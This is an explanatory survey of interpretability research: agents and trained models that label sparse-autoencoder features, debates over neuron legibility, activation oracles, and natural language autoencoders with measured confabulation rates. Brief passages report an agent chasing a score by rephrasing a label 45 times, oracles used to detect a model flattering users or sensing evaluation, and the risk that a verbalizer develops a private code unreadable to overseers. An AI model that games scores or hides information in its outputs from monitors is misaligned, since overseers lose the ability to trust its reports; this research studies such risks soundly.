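If explainers are at fault, it should help to let them do what a careful researcher does and test a label before settling on it. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this in a 2026 study on LessWrong, an online forum. They first checked 50 labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written with Delphi, EleutherAI's library, for features of Gemma 2 2B. By their criteria, 19 of the labels failed:

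- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of features that are better explained by their effect on the output.
- Three were hard to read. One took 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, where Parkhamchuk and Payne needed 14 words to describe times in formal event announcements.
- Two were factually wrong, including a label about short substrings for a feature active on tokens that end in "u".

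Many of the failures can't be blamed on the SAE, because better labels for these features had been found by hand. Delphi doesn't give the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes, so the failures on the seven output features aren't entirely the explainer's fault.

They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate features as an agent, meaning that it chose its own next steps. It could look up weak as well as strong activations, see which tokens a feature promoted, and steer the model under study. It could also test a hypothesis by writing texts, including pairs that differed in only one respect and texts meant to disprove it. One feature seemed to be about video but stayed inactive on sentences the agent wrote about music videos, so the agent concluded that it responded to recorded evidence. Delphi's label for another feature was about the preposition "on", but the agent correctly identified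 that the feature responded to nouns related to television.

These improvements didn't show up in the average scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features. Interpretability experts wrote one set, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
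| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Some of the problems came from the agent itself. On long runs it lost track of early findings, and it sometimes replaced a correct label with a worse one. On one feature it ran five rounds of tests, then rephrased the label 45 times to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because information about a feature's effects didn't raise the scores. It also cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $28,000 for an SAE with 16,384 features.

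Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may set a ceiling on the scores, and call their results weak evidence for this. The best label from any of the three sources averaged 91.6% for features whose activations are concentrated on one token, but 76.7% for the most diffuse features. But a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so those two methods can't have been at the ceiling.

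### Why the experts' labels scored badly

The experts' labels might have scored badly because they were worse, or because the test favors the way language models phrase things. One feature is active on "so far". Delphi's label named only that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label added "thus far" and "to date", specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, and scored 59%.

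A mistake about the feature probably doesn't explain this gap. The expert's label covers everything that Delphi's does, so a scorer that applied it correctly should recognize at least as many of the activating passages. Even if the additions were wrong, they would cause errors only on inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in a random sample. More likely, the label's qualifications led the scorer to misapply it. Another expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, was accurate when Parkhamchuk and Payne tested it by hand. It still scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, whereas an uninformative label should score about 50%.

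Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the other two sets of labels, was also the scorer. The experts were less than two points behind Delphi on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule.

Labels written by people don't always score poorly with language models. They scored higher than GPT-4's in OpenAI's 2023 study, and Paulo and colleagues found them about as good as the best explainers' labels. The experts here differed in trying to cover edge cases and weak activations. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, weaker activations make up more than 98% of a feature's activations and are much noisier than the strongest ones. A label that accounts for them needs qualifications, which make it harder to apply.

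The low scores are poor evidence that the experts understood the features less well. They don't show that the experts' labels were better either, since Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria and nobody compared the labels without knowing who had written them. A fairer test would have people and several language models apply each label to the same passages, including close negatives.

### Refinement and the effect of extra attempts

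Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (May 2026) report more success in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Their agent keeps several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, looks at where the best ones did badly, and revises them, up to four times.

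At least one revised label beat the original for 64% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini was the explainer, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would score highest 80% of the time. If the revisions were nearly identical to one another, the figure would be closer to 50%. The win rates therefore don't measure how much the revisions improved the labels, and GPT-4o mini's could be entirely due to the extra attempts.

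The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the explainer was clearly at fault. Its original label for a feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the feature activated mainly on informal French, which all four revised labels mentioned.

For another feature, the revisions never converged. "Coding snippets and equations" ranked slightly ahead of a label about medical research, and the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing between them. Checking for convergence helps separate the two kinds of failure, because if the agent has only missed a pattern, its labels should converge once it finds that pattern. But labels can also fail to converge because the agent never finds what the activating texts have in common.

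### Explainers trained on activations

An agent that tests its labels starts again with every feature. The researchers behind *SAEExplainer* instead trained an explainer to write labels that pass such tests. It doesn't read activating texts. They insert the feature's direction $v$ into one of the explainer's own activations $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

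The explainer then writes a label for whatever the direction represents. Its training has three steps:

1. The explainer learns the task by imitating labels from Neuronpedia.
2. It writes several candidate labels for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
3. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate and less likely to write one that sounded plausible but scored clearly lower.

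The researchers repeated the last two steps once with the improved explainer. They tested it on two layers in each of three models, using features that were not in its training data. The table compares the generative accuracy of the explainer's labels with that of the labels on Neuronpedia. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a label that strongly activate the feature.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
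|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

The features are the same in every column, so the differences must come from how each label was written. In four of the six layers, Claude's labels scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o mini's. The explainers therefore caused many of the failures, even though the choice of explainer had made little difference to Paulo and colleagues' scores. Generative accuracy is probably more sensitive to the choice of explainer, because a vague label may be enough to recognize an activating text but not to write one.

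SAEExplainer had an advantage in this comparison because its training rewarded something very close to generative accuracy. That reward could also favor labels that work as instructions for activating a feature. SAEExplainer's label for the feature about the Dart programming language names a particular library, a file, and terms such as "async" and "Future". A text written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. The label is much better than the old one about web development, but some of its details might be unnecessary, or too narrow to cover weaker activations.

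SAEExplainer also had the highest output score in five of the six layers, although its training had not rewarded effects on the output, so the improvement isn't only an effect of the reward. But more than 40% of the sentences written from its labels didn't strongly activate the features, and in the second Gemma 2 27B layer more than 70% didn't. Some of these failures may come from features that no short label could describe.

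### The case that most neurons are legible

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and helped start OpenAI's 2023 project on labelling neurons, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

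He attributes the difference partly to newer model designs and partly to better tools. One neuron seemed to respond to the Titanic and to some unrelated texts. In many of those texts the next word was "boat", which the tool didn't detect because it analyzed only earlier words. He also describes neurons whose meanings spread gradually during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An explainer given only the final activations could easily mistake these for unrelated meanings.

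The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If he is right about such cases, some of the failures that DECODE would classify as noisy are patterns that nobody has recognized yet. It would also mean that researchers could label a model's own neurons and wouldn't need SAEs.

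Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and how one defines "one thing". The "iy" neuron shows how open that definition is to interpretation. Its history makes sense, but a short label would still have to mention all three stages to predict its activations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, tested the idea more directly. Agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Given these descriptions, a language model could tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a good result, but random text contains few passages that resemble the activating ones without activating the neuron, so the descriptions could still be too broad. The model's simulated activations also repaired 73%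 of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron, but only where activations were strong.

Weak activations matter to this dispute because they made the experts' labels for SAE features so complicated. If the model hardly uses them, a label can reasonably leave them out. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on error, and the results were less encouraging. Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

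Fellows at Anthropic reached a partly similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computing with the Bible. Its automated label doesn't mention John because the explainer described the neuron's inputs rather than its output. A neuron that never adds two concepts at once could still add different concepts in different texts, so the finding doesn't show that every neuron has a single meaning.

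*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may conflict less than they seem to, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them work together to produce an answer.

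## Models trained to put activations into words

Someone using feature labels would have to look up every feature active at the last word of the sentence about webs, then piece the labels together to infer what the model had computed by that point. A verbalization is meant to be more direct, because the language model that writes it takes the activation itself as input.

A language model can take a middle-layer activation as input because the activation has the same length as the list of numbers that represents an input token. Researchers can write a prompt with a placeholder in it, replace the placeholder's numbers with an activation, and let the model continue. The rest of the prompt is ordinary text, such as a question about the activation.

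Training requires examples with correct answers, but nobody knows everything that an activation contains. Each training method therefore uses a substitute for the correct answer, and that substitute largely determines how far the model's verbalizations can be trusted.

### Prompting without training

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, avoid the problem by doing no training. They insert an activation into an unmodified model and rely on the model's general ability to interpret it.

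*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports an attempt of this kind with Qwen3-4B. The researchers averaged one layer's activations over a document and inserted the result into a prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the researchers instead had the model continue a prompt containing "The following is a scientific abstract", the output contained some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

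The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this weakness to unfamiliar input. An unmodified model has only ever received the numbers for tokens at that point, and the numbers for a middle-layer activation are quite different. Training can get the model used to these activations.

### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer questions about activations. They got their correct answers by controlling what the activations should contain:

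1. A language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about how an assistant following it would behave.
2. The model under study processes a conversation that includes the instruction, and the researchers record its activations.
3. A copy of that model receives the activations and a question, and learns to give the prepared answer.

The dataset has 16,732 items. In one, the instruction is to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, the question is "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?", and the answer mentions paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

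The answer is based on the instruction, and training assumes that the activation reflects that instruction. The abstract of the published version of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled". Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues think this assumption often fails (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). If the answer can't be recovered from the activation, the model can only improve by guessing, so training may teach it to guess.

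Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer any question about activations, and theirs learned from three kinds of examples:

- **Instructions.** These are the questions and answers from LatentQA.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" about texts from seven existing collections, whose labels provide the answers.
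- **Nearby text.** The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or after them. The text itself provides the answer, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

Karvonen and colleagues add each activation to the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, using the formula that SAEExplainer uses for feature directions. Training Qwen3-8B on about a million examples took 10 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Training the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on the same number took 90 hours on the newer H200.

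To check that oracles don't just repeat the input, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favorite foods. They then gave the oracles activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, and asked about the facts. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with a trained one. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. These figures are low, but the oracles had no training on the fictional people, so they must have read some of the facts from the activations.

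In many other tests, an oracle could do well by reconstructing the nearby text and working out the answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that text inversion explains many apparent successes, since oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby tokens. Someone who has the text could get the same answer by reading it.

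Bauer and colleagues tried to make text inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. The correct answer came from what the model went on to write, which is probably a better guide to its internal state than an instruction. Replacing LatentQA's questions with these raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing scores 0. Further changes, including using activations from several layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

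### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make answers traceable by splitting the system in two. An encoder scores each token's activation on 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 that score highest, much as an SAE keeps a few active features. A language model, the decoder, then receives these concepts and a question, but not the activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

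The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The researchers cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. The model under study reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third from the result. The passage itself provides the correct answers for training, as nearby text does for oracles.

The researchers then trained the decoder on conversations in which the model had made an assumption about the user, such as their marital status. The dataset's creators had identified these assumptions, which served as the correct answers, by asking the model several questions and keeping only the conversations in which its replies were consistent.

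The list of concepts can help to check the decoder's answers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects these errors, which is separate evidence that dates play a part.

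A second result is weaker. The same model refuses harmful requests and usually gives user safety as the reason. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal or formal contexts. But this label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many prompts unrelated to liability. The question is also leading, because it raises the possibility that the assistant is concerned about itself.

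The list also leaves out some of the information in the activations. Huang, Choi and colleagues tested whether the decoder could detect when a prompt had tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions. For one kind of trick, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it received the full activations instead of the list.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

All of these methods need either questions or text to predict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs neither for its main stage of training. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

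The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the pair a natural language autoencoder. Like an SAE, it rebuilds activations, but it does so from the description instead of a list of active features that someone has to label afterwards.

The **verbalizer** is a full copy of the model under study. Its prompt is a request to describe an activation, with a placeholder for the activation itself. The activation is scaled by a fixed factor and replaces the placeholder. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

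The **reconstructor** is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt. A final step multiplies its activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to produce the rebuilt activation.

Writing $h$ for an activation, $z$ for a description of it and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ for the activation that the reconstructor produces, the reconstruction loss is

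$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

This is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first, so only its direction matters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time. They also mention a similar unpublished proposal that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2023.

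### Measuring the reconstruction

The size of the loss means little by itself, because it depends on how much the activations differ from one another. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, one from a text about spiders and one from a text about tax law, and each had only two numbers. Their mean would be (0.5, 0.5).

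| Text | Activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tax law | (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.50 = 0.52$. A perfect reconstruction would give 1, and guessing the mean every time would give 0.

FVE uses squared distances, so a high value can make a reconstruction sound closer to the original than it is. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the rebuilt activation is typically about 55% as far from the original as the mean is.

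### A warm start from Claude's summaries

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if both parts began as copies of the model. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token, and its descriptions were nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, as a "warm start".

Claude read snippets of text cut off at random points and, for each one, listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. One snippet, about Korean history, ended mid-name at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted that the name "Joseon" needed completing and that the passage was written as a formal historical chronicle. The verbalizer learned to produce this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the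 activation from the summary.

Claude had no access to the activations, so it guessed from the text what a model would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating Claude's guesses, including any biases in them. After the warm start, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

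In the main stage, the pair no longer needs summaries. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. The smaller the error, the higher the reward.
3. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that earned the highest rewards.
4. Training also adjusts the reconstructor, so that it comes closer to the original activations when it reads these descriptions.

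The third step trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each description. The reconstructor can learn in the ordinary way, because its error changes smoothly as its parameters change, but a description consists of separate words and can't be adjusted by small amounts. If four descriptions of the same activation led to reconstruction errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the verbalizer would become more likely to write something like the last and less likely to write something like the first.

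Left to itself, this process might produce a private code that only the reconstructor could read. To prevent this, the researchers penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from its writing after the warm start. In simplified form, it is trained to maximize

$$-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV}\,\|\,\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the current verbalizer and $\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved between the two, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as FVE rose. The descriptions are therefore readable because of the warm start and the penalty, since good reconstruction doesn't require it.

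Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and reached an FVE of about 0.75.

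The descriptions also became more informative. For example, a language model that read only the descriptions correctly answered 86% of one set of classification questions about the Opus 4.6 activations, up from 83% earlier in training. The gain is small, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model given the original text would probably do very well on all of their tests.

They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor appears to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meaning rather than on their order or exact choice.

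### Nothing in the loss rewards truth

The reconstruction loss compares two lists of numbers. It doesn't reward a description for being true of the text, the activation or the model's computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, says that an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Suppose the verbalizer described every text about spiders as a text about scorpions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, so it could learn to produce spider activations when it reads "scorpions". As long as the verbalizer described real texts about scorpions in some other way, the loss could be as low as if every description were true. Translating the descriptions into French wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reconstructor would still produce spider activations when it read the French word for scorpions.

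*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument in general terms. To allow a good reconstruction, a description must contain enough information to identify the activation, but it can do so and still be wrong about what the activation represents or does.

In practice, two things limit the codes the pair can develop. The reconstructor starts as a language model that already associates "spider" with spiders, so true descriptions are probably the easiest to reconstruct from at first. The penalty also keeps the verbalizer's output close to summaries that were mostly about the actual text. Both are reasons to expect some truth in the descriptions, but they come from how training starts, not from the loss. False claims about the text are still common.

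Lek and colleagues show that the loss can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor can do no better than it could without the description. In general, if $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations that a description $z$ is used for, and the rebuilt activation also has length 1, the lowest error the reconstructor can achieve on average is

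$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

A description earns no reward for conveying information about the activation that doesn't change this mean. Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. In the example, if the noisy copy could have come from either east or north, the description "east or west" would show that it came from east. But Flow-NLA still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, so it may reward false claims too.

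A verbalizer can also write something true that the original model hadn't inferred. If the activation at the last word of the sentence about webs contained only "an animal that spins webs", the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could infer that the animal is a spider. Its description would then mention a spider even if the original model had not made that inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It is smaller for probes and SAEs because their simple arithmetic leaves less room for inference.

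### Asking a question or reading a description

An oracle is more useful than a natural language autoencoder to a researcher who knows what to look for, because it answers the researcher's question. The autoencoder writes whatever it was trained to write. Its description has only four or five passages and may not mention the property the researcher cares about, even if the activation contains it.

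A description of a model's activations is more useful when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before it wrote any, which suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to this idea.

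Descriptions take much more compute than an oracle's answers. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is more than six times the chip-hours used to train the oracle for the larger Llama model, although the chips were different. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take around five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. An oracle can reply in one word and can read many activations at once. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle's average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one.

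The main weakness of questions is that they can suggest their own answers. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then took activations from the words recommending walking in 16 responses and asked an activation oracle about them in three ways.

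| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Only the wording changed, so the first result reflects the question more than the activations. But the third question offers two answers, and the oracle will usually give one of them even if the activations contain nothing relevant. On activations from unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy and recipes, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases.

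Such answers can still be informative if researchers know what the oracle says by default. Jo also used activations from just before the recommendation, and the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 4 of 23 for the unrelated prompts. A preference for "drive" can't explain that difference, though because of that preference, an answer of "drive" would have told researchers very little. The samples are small and come from one question to one model.

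Other oracles have similar habits. Bauer and colleagues found that those based on Qwen models often answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user, and ranking cases by this probability would put a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83% of the time. The oracle had therefore extracted useful information from the activations that didn't show in its one-word answers.

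Researchers can reduce these problems by varying the question or repeating it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then asking again with the two words reversed and averaging the results. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle ten times for a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight of the ten answers agreed in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those were right. Checking for agreement wouldn't catch a default answer like "drive", because the oracle would repeat it every time.

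Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted claim is better evidence than an answer to a question. If they had asked an oracle whether Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, "yes" could have been a plausible guess. A description that mentions Russian when no question has suggested it is harder to dismiss as a guess.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the warm-start prompt also influenced the descriptions. It gave Claude a list of things to look for, including grammar, genre and what the text would say next, and the verbalizer learned to write about the same things. In effect, every description is an answer to the same question about what a model would use to predict the next token. This can't explain why a particular description mentions Russian, but it may affect which kinds of information the descriptions tend to include.

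*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) combines the two approaches. One model turns the activation into text without receiving a question, so the question can't influence the text, as in Predictive Concept Decoders. A separate model then answers questions from that text. The second model could still guess, but a researcher can read the text and check whether it supports the answer.

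## False claims in verbalizations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", although the prompt contained nothing like it. The description also mentioned rabbits repeatedly, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

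The quotation is a confabulation, a specific and fluent claim that nothing in the evidence supports. The evidence is an activation, which nobody can read directly, so researchers compare the description with the text the model had processed. This comparison can show that the white jacket was made up, but not whether the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit", because the text doesn't record what the model was thinking.

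A claim can also be false about the text but reflect something in the activation. A model reading about a Korean dynasty might represent a king whom the passage never names. A description that says the passage mentions him is wrong about the passage but may reflect a real association. Published error rates include such claims because the claims are checked against the text.

### How many claims are false

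Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and judge them. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specifics. Another research group, citing the paper, gives the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, so these figures are approximate.

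Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. An error like this is harder to notice than the white jacket error because it fits the subject.

The open models do worse. Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model to label each claim in the descriptions as supported by the preceding text, contradicted by it or unsupported. In a separate test, a language model was given only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

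| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

These error rates aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6 because the judges and definitions differed. The table shows that a description can be mostly false and still identify the text it came from. One source text said that the real name of the singer Jonn Hart is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that someone's real name was about to appear, but it gave three names, all wrong.

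Knowing the topic might be enough to pick a continuation from ten candidates, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how many times more probability a language model gave to the right answer when it had the right description rather than the other text's. The typical ratio rose early in training from 2–3 to 3–11, depending on the model. The descriptions therefore convey some specifics as well as the topic.

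Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, and they take this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their measure of confabulation, which also counts writing defects, had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with FVE. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes the errors, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. But it suggests that the flat rate for the Claude models may not hold for others.

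With Flow-NLA, an alternative reward, the share of false claims ended at 61% to 73% instead of 78% to 84%. This is an improvement, but most claims were still false.

### Carthage and the false warm start

The verbalizer first learns to write by imitating Claude's summaries, a stage called the warm start, so its errors could come from those summaries. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that tested this with Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers corrupted the summaries and changed nothing else.

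They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of its 780 rounds. This makes sense because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation.

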